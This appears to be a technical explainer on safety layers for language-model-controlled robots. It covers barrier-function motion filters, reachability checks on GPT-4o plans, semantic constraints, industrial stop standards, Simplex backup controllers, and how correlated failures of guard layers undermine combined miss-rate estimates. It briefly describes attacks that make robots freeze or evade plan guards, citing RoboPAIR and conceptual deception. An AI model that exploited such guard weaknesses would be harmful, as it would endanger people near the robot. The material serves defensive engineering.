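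In unfamiliar rooms, on tasks with an unusable object, a planner called CAPEAM succeeded 6.15% of the time on its own and 27.69% with ADAPT. A simple rule given the true state of every object by the simulator reached 46.15%. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in recognising the state of objects, although more than half the tasks failed even when those states were known.

The researchers switched ADAPT on only for tasks with an unusable object, so these success rates don't measure how often it would delay a task needlessly. The three categories also concern usability, not danger. If somebody has left a fork in the microwave, the check may classify the microwave as occupied and make the robot wait, which would not remove the fork.

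### Control barrier functions

Once the robot starts to move, a physical filter has to run many times a second to keep it within limits. A common method uses a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that has to stay at least *s* metres from a person, *h* = *D* − *s*, where *D* is the current distance between them.

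One could require that *h* never decreases, but then the robot could never approach anyone, even from across a hall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the less restrictive condition that engineers now use:

*ḣ* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when the robot is far from the limit, but not to fall at all when the robot is at the limit. If the robot starts within the limit and always satisfies the condition, it stays within the limit.

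The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where the gain γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. If the robot moves towards the person at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and the person moves towards the robot at *v*<sub>p</sub>, the distance shrinks at *v*<sub>r</sub> + *v*<sub>p</sub>, and the condition becomes

*v*<sub>r</sub> ≤ γ(*D* − *s*) − *v*<sub>p</sub>

Suppose the planner commands 1.5 metres per second towards a person standing still 1.2 metres away. With a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and a gain of 1 per second, the filter cuts the speed to 1 × (1.2 − 0.5) = 0.7 metres per second. If the person is walking towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 metres per second. The table gives the speed after filtering at other distances.

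| Distance | Person standing still | Person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s (unchanged) | 1.5 m/s (unchanged) |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s (unchanged) | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | −0.2 m/s (backs away) |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s (backs away) |

If the person stands still, the robot slows down smoothly as it approaches. Starting 1.2 metres away, it would be about 0.76 metres away after one second and 0.59 after two, getting closer to the 0.5-metre limit without reaching it. If a sensor error or a push puts the robot 0.4 metres from the person, *h* is −0.1 and the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

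### Changing the command as little as possible

A real command has several components, such as forward speed, sideways speed and the speed of each joint. The filter looks for the permitted command *u* closest to the one that the planner or VLA asked for:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>commanded</sub>‖² subject to *ḣ* ≥ −α(*h*)

If the command is 1.5 metres per second towards the stationary person and 0.4 sideways, the result is 0.7 towards the person, with the sideways speed unchanged. For most robots *ḣ* depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve very quickly. The developer can add further conditions for other people, walls, joint limits and the robot's own body.

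*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control, where the car ahead changes speed much as a person near a robot might. It makes the safe distance a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed a soft one, so when the two conflict, the car drops below the chosen speed to keep its distance. For robots running a VLA, Taheri and colleagues describe a similar filter, VLSA, which models the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and changes the command only when a collision is imminent. The filter corrects the current command but does not revise the rest of the task.

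### Braking, conflicts and dead ends

The example so far assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot already moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres to stop. If it is 1.2 metres from the person when the filter first acts, it will stop less than 8 centimetres away. Including the braking distance in the barrier function prevents this:

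*h* = *D* − *s* − *v*<sub>r</sub>²/(2*a*)

where *a* is the braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres from a still person, this *h* reaches zero at about 1.18 metres per second, so the filter has to bring the robot below that speed before it gets there. Reaction time needs a further margin.

A high gain makes the braking problem worse. In the simple version, a gain of 2 would allow 1.4 metres per second at 1.2 metres, but the robot would have to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared. With a gain of 1, it would have to brake at 0.7 metres per second squared. The developer therefore has to choose a gain that suits both the brakes and how close people are comfortable with the robot coming.

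Sometimes no command satisfies every condition. In the table, a person approaching at 0.8 metres forces the robot to reverse, which it cannot do if there is a wall behind it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the optimisation may have no solution when safety limits conflict with what the motors can do. For machines with linear dynamics, they derive tests that the developer can run in advance to check whether a solution exists throughout a region. For other robots, the developer needs a fallback for when the solver finds no solution.

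The filter can also get the robot stuck. If its destination is directly behind a person who is standing still, the planner keeps commanding the robot forward and the filter keeps slowing it. The command has no sideways component, so the robot never goes round the person. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unintended resting points, as well as cases where the robot circles endlessly or keeps moving away. None of these behaviours breaks the safety limit, but the planner has to detect the lack of progress and choose another route.

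Finding a suitable barrier function *h* is hard for a machine with many limits. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) start from a set of states that the controller can always keep the machine within, and turn that set directly into a barrier function. A single parameter sets how aggressively the filter intervenes. The safety guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within known bounds. They also offer a faster, learned approximation for machines with little computing time, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

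### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every position the robot could reach over the next few steps, allowing for uncertainty, and rejects a movement if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots that GPT-4o drives directly. The model receives the robot's position, distance readings and target, and returns speeds and turning rates for the next three to five steps.

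Suppose a robot moves along a line, its starting position is known to within 2 centimetres, and each step moves it 10 centimetres, with an error of up to 2 centimetres from noise. After three steps it should be at 30 centimetres, but it could be anywhere from 22 to 38. An obstacle at 35 centimetres is beyond the expected position but inside the reachable range, so the filter rejects the plan.

In more dimensions, the researchers represent each range as a zonotope, a shape with a centre and a set of directions in which it extends. They do not use a hand-written model of the robot. They first record 600 steps of the robot moving in an empty space, and their software uses these data to calculate zonotopes large enough to contain every possible outcome. Near an obstacle, each cycle works as follows:

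1. GPT-4o proposes a plan.
2. The software calculates the reachable set for each step and tests whether any of the sets overlaps an obstacle.
3. If one does, the software adjusts the speeds and turning rates to move the sets away from the obstacle.
4. If it cannot find a safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.
5. The robot carries out the first step, and the cycle starts again.

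The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a safe state and can remain there by braking. At every later step, it has either a new plan that avoids all obstacles and ends in a stop, or the rest of an old one. As long as several assumptions hold, it therefore never collides, whatever GPT-4o proposes.

| Subject | What the proof assumes | What could break it in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The robot's motion varies smoothly with its state and commands, and the recorded data cover its possible movements densely enough | A heavy load or a wet floor that was absent from the recordings |
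| Disturbances | Noise stays within a known bound | A dog bumps into the robot |
| Sensors | The robot detects all obstacles instantly | A glass door |
| Obstacles | They do not move | A child walks in |
| Braking | The robot can stop within a fixed number of steps and stay still | A steep ramp |

The sensor assumption can be relaxed if the robot detects every obstacle while it is still beyond its stopping distance. But the simulated robot's laser scanner took only one reading every 5 degrees. At two metres, neighbouring readings are about 17 centimetres apart, so a chair leg could fall between them.

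The simulated TurtleBot3 had no collisions in tests with three or five obstacles and plans of three to ten steps. It could pass within 0.1 metres of obstacles, whereas an older filter that checked only one step ahead needed 0.5 metres of clearance and still sometimes failed to prevent a collision. A small real vehicle, the JetRacer, also reached its target safely, but ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position, so it had much better position data than a household robot would have.

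Looking further ahead takes more computing time. One check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. GPT-4o was slower still, because the provider's usage limits held it to at most about 1.5 plans per second. At that rate, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 33 centimetres between plans.

### Limits that depend on meaning

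A filter based only on geometry treats a cup of water and a dry sponge alike, so it lets the arm carry either one over an open laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter whose limits depend on what the robot is holding and what is nearby.

The robot first builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images and labels the objects in it. For each object, GPT-4o then determines whether the item in the gripper would be unsafe in any of 12 positions relative to the object, such as above or under it, and whether the arm should approach the object with extra caution. It also determines whether the arm may rotate the item freely.

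The software turns each unsafe position into a barrier function. It fits a rounded shape around the forbidden space, and for "above the laptop" it extends the shape upwards beyond the arm's reach. In the simplest case, the shape is an ellipsoid:

*h* = (*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)² + (*z*/*c*)² − 1

where *x*, *y* and *z* give the gripper's position relative to the centre, and *a*, *b* and *c* are half the shape's width, depth and height. If *a* is 0.2 metres and the gripper is 0.3 metres to one side, *h* is 1.25 and the position is safe. At 0.1 metres it is −0.75, and the gripper is over the laptop. The filter combines these conditions with ordinary limits on collisions and joint movement in a single quadratic program, which it solves 45 times a second.

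Caution changes the function α. In one demonstration, the filter used α(*h*) = *h*² normally and *h*²/4 when cautious, which cut the arm's maximum speed towards the same boundary to a quarter.

The researchers tested the filter on a real arm with a person steering it by remote control. They measured the share of time the arm broke any limit, over 40 movements for each type of filter. The table gives the averages for some of the combinations.

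| Objects on the table | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0% |

The semantic filter also kept learned controllers in a real kitchen from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. It therefore covers a case close to the fork example without needing the user's request. The filter did not slow users down in a small study of moving bottles by remote control, where they completed 132 tasks per hour with it and 120 without it.

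As in the safety chip's tests, the zeros cover only the limits that the filter enforced, so the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers is just as important. When the researchers asked about each pair of objects separately, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct constraints in a test set of more than 50, but only 60% of the constraints it named were correct. Asking for all the constraints at once lowered these figures to 78% and 29%. The researchers had adjusted the prompt using this test set, so results on new objects may be worse. The needless constraints would mostly cause detours, but in a crowded kitchen they could leave the arm with no permitted path.

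The filter penalises tilting the cup rather than forbidding it, because a hard limit would make the optimisation more likely to have no solution. The penalty reduced the gripper's median turning speed by 75%, but it doesn't guarantee that no water spills. The scenes were also static apart from the objects the robot moved, so the tests don't show how the filter would respond if somebody slid a laptop under the cup.

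### What industrial rules require

Factories had to limit robot motion long before language models existed. The international standards body ISO published a new edition of its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the installation around it.

| Subject | What Part 1 covers |
|---|---|
| Speed | Monitoring of speed limits |
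| Stopping | Emergency, protective and normal stops, and limits on stopping time and distance |
| Space | Mechanical, electromechanical and software limits on where the robot can move |
| Separation | Speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a moving robot away from people |
| Force | Power and force limiting, for robots that may touch people |

Separation monitoring, like the barrier function example, requires more room for a faster robot. Force limiting permits contact but keeps the force below the level that would injure someone. The limits come from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066. Feng and colleagues explain that it tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. According to IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, the 2025 edition moves this material into Part 2.

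A robot arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms carries 4.5 joules at 1.5 metres per second and about 1 joule at 0.7 metres per second. The object the robot holds also affects how much pressure a given force produces. A force of 50 newtons produces 50 newtons per square centimetre through a blunt surface of 1 square centimetre, but 5,000 through a blade edge with a hundredth of that area. A force limit that is safe for an empty gripper may therefore be dangerous when the robot holds a knife.

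The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and may therefore use less reliable safety controls, while most industrial robots belong in Class II. The edition specifies how to measure a Class I robot's maximum force, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview from ANSI, the US standards body.

Part 1 does not cover healthcare robots or consumer products, so it is not enough on its own for a household robot. The Robot Report notes that Part 2 emphasises risk assessment, which is easier when the engineers know what the robot will do. A language-conditioned robot may receive a task that nobody assessed. Limits on speed, force and separation still apply to that task, but the engineers may have assumed a different tool or load in their assessment.

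### What a motion filter cannot detect

Liu and colleagues found that research on defences concentrates on actions and on protection while the robot is running, which makes this one of the better-studied layers. But a filter can only enforce limits on what it measures. A cup follows the same path whether it contains water or bleach, so limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles would not stop a robot from bringing someone bleach instead of water.

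| Harm | Speed, distance and force limits | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Can prevent it | Can prevent it |
| Water spills on a laptop | No | Can prevent it if the labels are right |
| The robot serves bleach as water | No | Only with a label for the contents and a rule against serving it |
| A metal cup goes into the microwave | No | Can prevent it if the robot recognises the metal |
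| The stove stays on after cooking | No | No |

Limits on motion don't prevent a robot from leaving the kitchen with the stove on, so that hazard requires a plan check that keeps a record of earlier actions. To prevent collisions, the motion filter needs an accurate position for the person. It also needs a safe fallback action other than stopping, because stopping can cause harm, for instance if the robot is holding a hot pan over someone.

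The robot could treat unknown contents as it treats unseen space, assuming the worst until it has better information. It could assume an unlabelled cup holds a harmful liquid, keep the cup upright and away from food, and refuse to serve it until it has read the bottle's label or asked the user. This would make the robot slower and more annoying to use, but it can't find out what is in the cup by limiting speed, force or distance.

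## Deciding what the robot does when a check fires

Unlike a chatbot, which has nothing left to do once it refuses a request, a robot may be halfway through a task when a check fires, and stopping there may be dangerous. For example, one of the seven harmful behaviours in Ravichandran and colleagues' tests was blocking an emergency exit, and a robot that stops in the exit's doorway blocks it even if a safety check made it stop.

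Alexander Robey, one of RoboGuard's designers, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that shutting down at a preset limit was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. But a robot that accepts open-ended instructions can end up in situations nobody anticipated. Attackers can also try to make a robot stop. Researchers have altered camera images so that a VLA stops acting altogether, and an attacker could do the same to a robot that freezes at every alarm just by setting one off.

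### Choosing a response

The right response depends on whether the robot has started, how much time it has and whether it can safely stay as it is.

| Response | When it is right | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse before starting | The request or plan is dangerous and the robot is idle | The task would remove a danger, such as a lit burner |
| Stop | The robot is stable, out of the way and holding nothing dangerous | It is in a doorway or holding a hot pan |
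| Slow down | The danger is uncertain or still some distance away | The robot is blocking a route that people need |
| Replan | The goal is harmless, one step is not, and there is time | Somebody is walking towards the robot |
| Move to a safe posture | The present position is dangerous and a safer one is close | The robot can't see whether the way there is clear |
| Ask a person | The robot lacks a fact and can safely wait | The only person available gave the harmful order |

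The robot usually has to reach a state in which it can wait before it asks a person what to do. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see the machine's movements and surroundings, directly or indirectly. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor is giving orders. A household robot could likewise let a person choose among safe options but not switch off the physical filter.

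### A simple controller behind a clever one

The planner is a poor choice for carrying out the response, because its output may have triggered the check. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The lecture slides *Using simplicity to control complexity* give the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight software has a sophisticated new controller and an older one, based on the 747's, as a backup.

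The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still recover after the robot carries out the clever controller's command, not whether the command is a good one. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall, the backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The backup needs 0.5 metres to stop, and the robot covers another 0.1 metres before the next check. If the robot can't speed up in that time, the monitor has to switch to the backup by the time the wall is 0.6 metres away.

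The monitor can also return control once the robot is safe and stable, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). It should wait until the robot is well clear of the limit, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

A backup's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. If engineers can prove recovery only for a small region, the monitor will interrupt the clever controller more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce this problem by keeping several backups and calculating the safe region while the robot runs. Their system kept mobile robots safe despite injected faults. It also worked with a clever controller trained by behaviour cloning, the usual training method for VLAs. Switching decisions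 took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

These robots only had to follow a path, which is much easier than working in a kitchen. But the pattern suits language models because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it limits the learned controller's authority instead of verifying the controller. In principle, a developer can then replace the planner without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety argument depend on the planner, so a developer who updates the planner should check whether the old argument did.

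The backup can be simple only if the safe state is simple. For a wheeled robot with empty hands, braking is usually enough. A robot holding a boiling pot needs a clear surface to put it on. To find one, the backup may have to use the same scene description as the plan check, so an error in that description could make both fail.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. The descriptions below follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and its *Glossary*.

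| Category | What happens | Effect on an arm carrying a pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power at once and each joint brakes as fast as it can | The arm may leave its path and spill the contents |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The arm stops on its path, and its brakes then have to hold the pan |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and the power stays on | The motors keep holding the pan and can move it again |

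A category 0 stop is often the roughest, although it sounds the safest. It is still necessary when the fault is in the safety controls, because controlled braking may then be unreliable. Category 2 is not permitted for a shutdown in the event of danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, even though it seems best for the pan. A robot could instead put the pan down under power and then make a category 1 stop.

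The EU regulation allows this. An emergency stop has to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. The regulation also prohibits a machine from dropping anything it is holding during a power cut, so a gripper that needs power to stay closed would be unsuitable for hot pans.

### Robots that fall over without power

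A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of the moving arm in the earlier example. Even a category 1 stop is safe only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that an early version of its humanoid robot Digit used a safety controller outside the robot, and that communication problems with it could make the robot fall, a new hazard created by the safety system itself. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop that also works when the robot loses its connection. The company still kept these robots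 behind barriers.

Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary. The article adds that legged robots remain a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled ones. Sitting down takes time and space, so the robot has to check that nobody is behind it.

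Standards for robots that need active control to stay balanced are unfinished. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. The main attempt to fill the gap is ISO 25785-1, which is still a committee draft. It covers actively balanced robots that could become unstable without power, as described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion around mid-2028.

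Even the finished standard will not cover homes, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots outside industry.

A draft Chinese guideline from August 2026 would make 2028 the deadline for writing a hundred or more major standards on humanoids (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The detailed requirements of these mandatory standards are still to come.

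### What existing guards do after a block

RoboGuard replaces a rejected plan with a safety formula, not a movement, so other software still has to find an action that satisfies the formula. If the formula contains only prohibitions, the robot can satisfy it by doing nothing, which is fine if it hasn't started.

The check can wrongly approve doing nothing when a robot is in the middle of a task. The published algorithm starts the automaton from its initial state at every check, so it has no record that the robot is already standing in a doorway. Doing nothing then satisfies the doorway formula, even though the robot is blocking the way. A developer could fix this by treating "stay here" as a plan and checking it from the robot's current position.

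*RoboSafe* can insert a corrective action as well as block a dangerous one. On the long tasks in SafeAgentBench, robots with RoboSafe made and carried out a safe plan 32% of the time, compared with 8% for robots without a guard. With ThinkSafe, which can only block, the figure was 4%. The paper attributes ThinkSafe's poor result to the fact that it blocked harmless steps, which made whole tasks fail. A guard that only blocks can therefore be worse than no guard for temporal hazards.

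Inserting an action works only if the guard has a remedy for the hazard. For a forgotten burner, the obvious remedy is to turn off the stove, but no single action is always right when a child walks towards a robot that is holding a knife. Just blocking the robot's next action would leave it holding the knife.

The safety chip explains the violation to the planner and asks it for a new plan. This is the most flexible of the three responses, and it suits an idle robot whose plan has steps in the wrong order. It also relies most on the planner, even though the planner has just produced an unsafe plan.

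### When replanning goes on too long

Each new plan is another chance for the check to make a mistake. Suppose a check misses a share *m* of unsafe plans, and the planner answers every rejection with another unsafe plan. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* plans gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *m* = 5%, this is 5% for one plan, 14% for three, 30% for seven and 64% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent. A check may reject the same bad idea every time, which lowers the risk. But explaining the violation may help the planner find a plan that satisfies the rule but keeps the hazard, for example by moving an object that the rule forbids it to switch off.

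Explanations can help attackers too. Attacks on RoboGuard succeeded slightly more often when the attacker had its formulas and reasoning. The developer can limit this risk by sending the violated rule to the planner and only a short refusal to the user.

Replanning also takes time. If each attempt takes 2 seconds, seven attempts take 14 seconds, long enough for a child walking at 1 metre per second to cross most homes. The robot should therefore reach a state where it can wait before the planner tries again. The developer should also limit the number of attempts and the total time. When the robot reaches either limit, the backup controller should take over, and the robot should not carry out the last rejected plan.

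### A boiling pot and a child

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying a boiling pot from the stove to the sink at 0.5 metres per second, with the burner still on, when a child walks in.

Braking as hard as possible would be a mistake, because it may throw boiling water towards the child. Braking at 5 metres per second squared instead of 1 cuts the stopping distance from 12.5 centimetres to 2.5, but it also tilts the surface of the water more. Under steady braking, the slope equals the deceleration divided by gravity. In a pot 24 centimetres wide, the water at the front therefore rises by about 6 centimetres instead of 1.2, and sloshing can take it higher.

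The best response is to put the pot down out of the child's reach, if there is time. If the child is at distance *D* and walks at speed *v*<sub>p</sub>, and the robot has to keep her at least *s* away from the pot, the time available is

*t* = (*D* − *s*) / *v*<sub>p</sub>

If the child is 4 metres away and walking at 1 metre per second, and the minimum distance is 1 metre, the robot has 3 seconds to act. If it needs 2 seconds to lower the pot onto the worktop beside it, it should put the pot down. If it needs 5, it should hold the pot level and as far from the child as it can, sound a warning and call an adult. This is worse than putting the pot down, because the child may still reach for it.

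The table gives a response for each layer that might fire.

| Layer | What it detects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the instruction | Somebody tells the robot to hand the pot to the child | Refuse the new instruction and put the pot down |
| Steering | The same instruction, after which the planner writes a refusal and no next step | Let the backup controller put the pot down |
| Failure probe in a VLA | The robot is likely to drop the pot | Slow down and lower it onto the nearest clear surface |
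| Scene check | The child's recorded position is old, or two sensors disagree about it | Treat the doubtful space as occupied, slow down and look again |
| Plan check, next step | The route to the sink crosses the child's path | Cancel the route and use the nearest worktop |
| Plan check, earlier steps | The burner is still on | Put the pot down first, then turn off the burner when the way is clear |
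| Feasibility check | The worktop is full | Hold the pot level, sound a warning and call an adult |
| Physical filter | The child is too close | Brake gently, and back away if the space behind is clear |
| Fault monitor | A motor or controller is failing | Make a category 1 stop, or category 0 if controlled braking is impossible |

The backup controller should carry out all the urgent movements in this table. If each layer moved the robot directly, the filter might back it away from the worktop while the plan check was making it put the pot there.

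Most of the responses also need a clear surface nearby, and the robot has little time to look for one after the child has come in. It should choose surfaces along the route before it lifts the pot and check that they are still clear as it moves. If it finds none, the plan check should reject the task while the pot is still on the stove.

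## Combining the layers and setting their thresholds

Developers usually know how often each layer of a defence misses a hazard on its own, but multiplying those rates can underestimate how many hazards get past all the layers. For two layers that each miss 20% of hazards, multiplying gives 4%, when the real figure can be several times higher.

### Why miss rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose 80% of hazards are easy to detect and 20% are hard. Each of two layers misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones.

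| Hazards | Share of all hazards | Missed by each layer | Missed by both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Multiplying the layers' miss rates works within each row, because the example assumes that the layers fail independently on hazards of equal difficulty. A hazard that one layer has missed is probably a hard one, though, so multiplying doesn't work for the total. The other layer misses 65% of those hazards (13/20), compared with 20% of all hazards.

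Adding more layers of the same kind reduces missed hazards slowly. A third layer would cut the share of hazards that get through to about 10%, and ten layers would cut it to about 2%. Multiplying the miss rates of the ten layers would instead predict that only one hazard in ten million gets through.

The general formula comes from research on redundant software, in which several teams write the same program separately so that correct versions can outvote a faulty one. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is then

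P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In every other case, two versions produced in the same way fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their developers never spoke to each other.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. AI coding agents wrote 48 programs from one specification, using models from several companies and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous safety rule could likewise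 cause errors in every robot defence built from it.

Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed in the test.

### Layers with different weaknesses

The layers of a robot's defence are built in different ways, so a hazard that is hard for one may be easy for another. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the formula for this case:

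P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for layers A and B. If it is negative, the combination misses fewer hazards than multiplying the layers' miss rates predicts. Suppose each layer still misses 5% of its easy cases and 80% of its hard ones, but the 20% of hazards that are hard for A are all easy for B, and vice versa. The combination then misses 1.75% of hazards, compared with 13% when the same hazards are hard for both.

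A weaker layer can therefore be the better addition. If the existing layer misses 20% of hazards, adding a layer that misses 40% of hazards at every level of difficulty would reduce the share missed to 8%. Adding a second copy of the existing layer would reduce it only to 13%.

Guards differ in which attacks they miss. In Wang and colleagues' guardrail benchmark, two classifiers read each request before the robot planned anything. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 67.22% of requests disguised by an attack called conceptual deception, but only 14.77% of those produced by RoboPAIR. EMBGuard, a classifier made for robots, missed 35.45% of the conceptual deception requests and 64.65% of the RoboPAIR requests.

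Across the five attacks in the benchmark, the two classifiers missed an average of 40.00% and 33.07% of requests. If their misses were independent, both would miss 13.2%. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and then averaging gives 12.4%, which is slightly lower because the classifiers are weak against different attacks. Both estimates are probably too low, because some requests within each type of attack are harder than others for both classifiers.

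When the same classifiers checked the finished plan, their miss rates varied much less between attacks, from 41% to 48% for Llama Guard and from 35% to 43% for EMBGuard. This consistency makes a plan check useful alongside a probe, even if the check's average miss rate is no lower.

### What the layers share

Two layers can look different and still depend on the same thing.

| Shared item | Layers that may depend on it | How they could fail together |
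|---|---|---|
| Base model | Planner, probe, steering, and a plan check that uses the same model | The model has never learned that two cleaning products are dangerous together |
| Words of the request | Text filter, probe, steering | The danger is in the room and the request doesn't mention it |
| Scene description | Plan check, feasibility check, physical filter, backup controller | The map omits a child |
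| Vision network | Planner, object detector, scene description | A misleading label makes all of them misidentify an object |
| Training examples | Probe, steering, guard model | All the examples come from kitchens, and the robot is in a garage |

A probe and a steering vector on the same planner are the most closely related pair of layers, because they use the same hidden states and words, and often the same examples. An operator can make them more independent by running the probe on a separate open model. Wang and colleagues measured 57 to 146 milliseconds per instruction for PRISM on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is fast enough for a check that runs once per request.

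The scene description may be the most dangerous shared item, because the plan check and the physical filter both rely on it and are supposed to back each other up. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, a 2026 case study of a satellite catalogue, describes two checks that imported the same set of constants. The checks always interpreted a status code the same way, so every error in those constants passed both. Somebody found the errors only by consulting the source's own documentation. The equivalent for a robot is to measure the room again with a sensor that doesn't feed the map.

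Vision networks are easy to overlook because they are built into other products. *Safety in Embodied AI* notes that many systems use the same standard networks, such as CLIP, and inherit their weaknesses. Errors in sensor data also spread to the layers above. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a forged GPS signal can cause unsafe navigation without any check on meaning detecting the forgery.

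Testing can also create a shared weakness. Popov and Littlewood point out that some kinds of testing, such as comparing the versions' outputs, make each version more reliable but also make the versions more alike. A developer who corrects the probe, the guard model and the plan rules using one list of failures takes the same risk, because the layers will all improve on the listed failures but may not improve on any others. Reserving some examples for only one layer reduces this risk.

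### The case for modular guardrails

The ICML 2026 position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that no single layer is enough. If safety depends only on the model's training, nothing stops an unsafe command when the model is wrong. A physical filter cannot detect when the context makes handing somebody a knife dangerous. A plan check can detect that, but it cannot prevent a collision once the arm is moving.

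The paper therefore proposes two gates. The decision gate rejects unsuitable plans and asks for a new plan or a clarification. The action gate corrects motor commands, and every command must pass through it before reaching the motors. Because the modules are separate, a developer can test or replace one without retraining the rest. The guard should not share parameters or training objectives with the planner, and it should share as little training data with the planner as possible.

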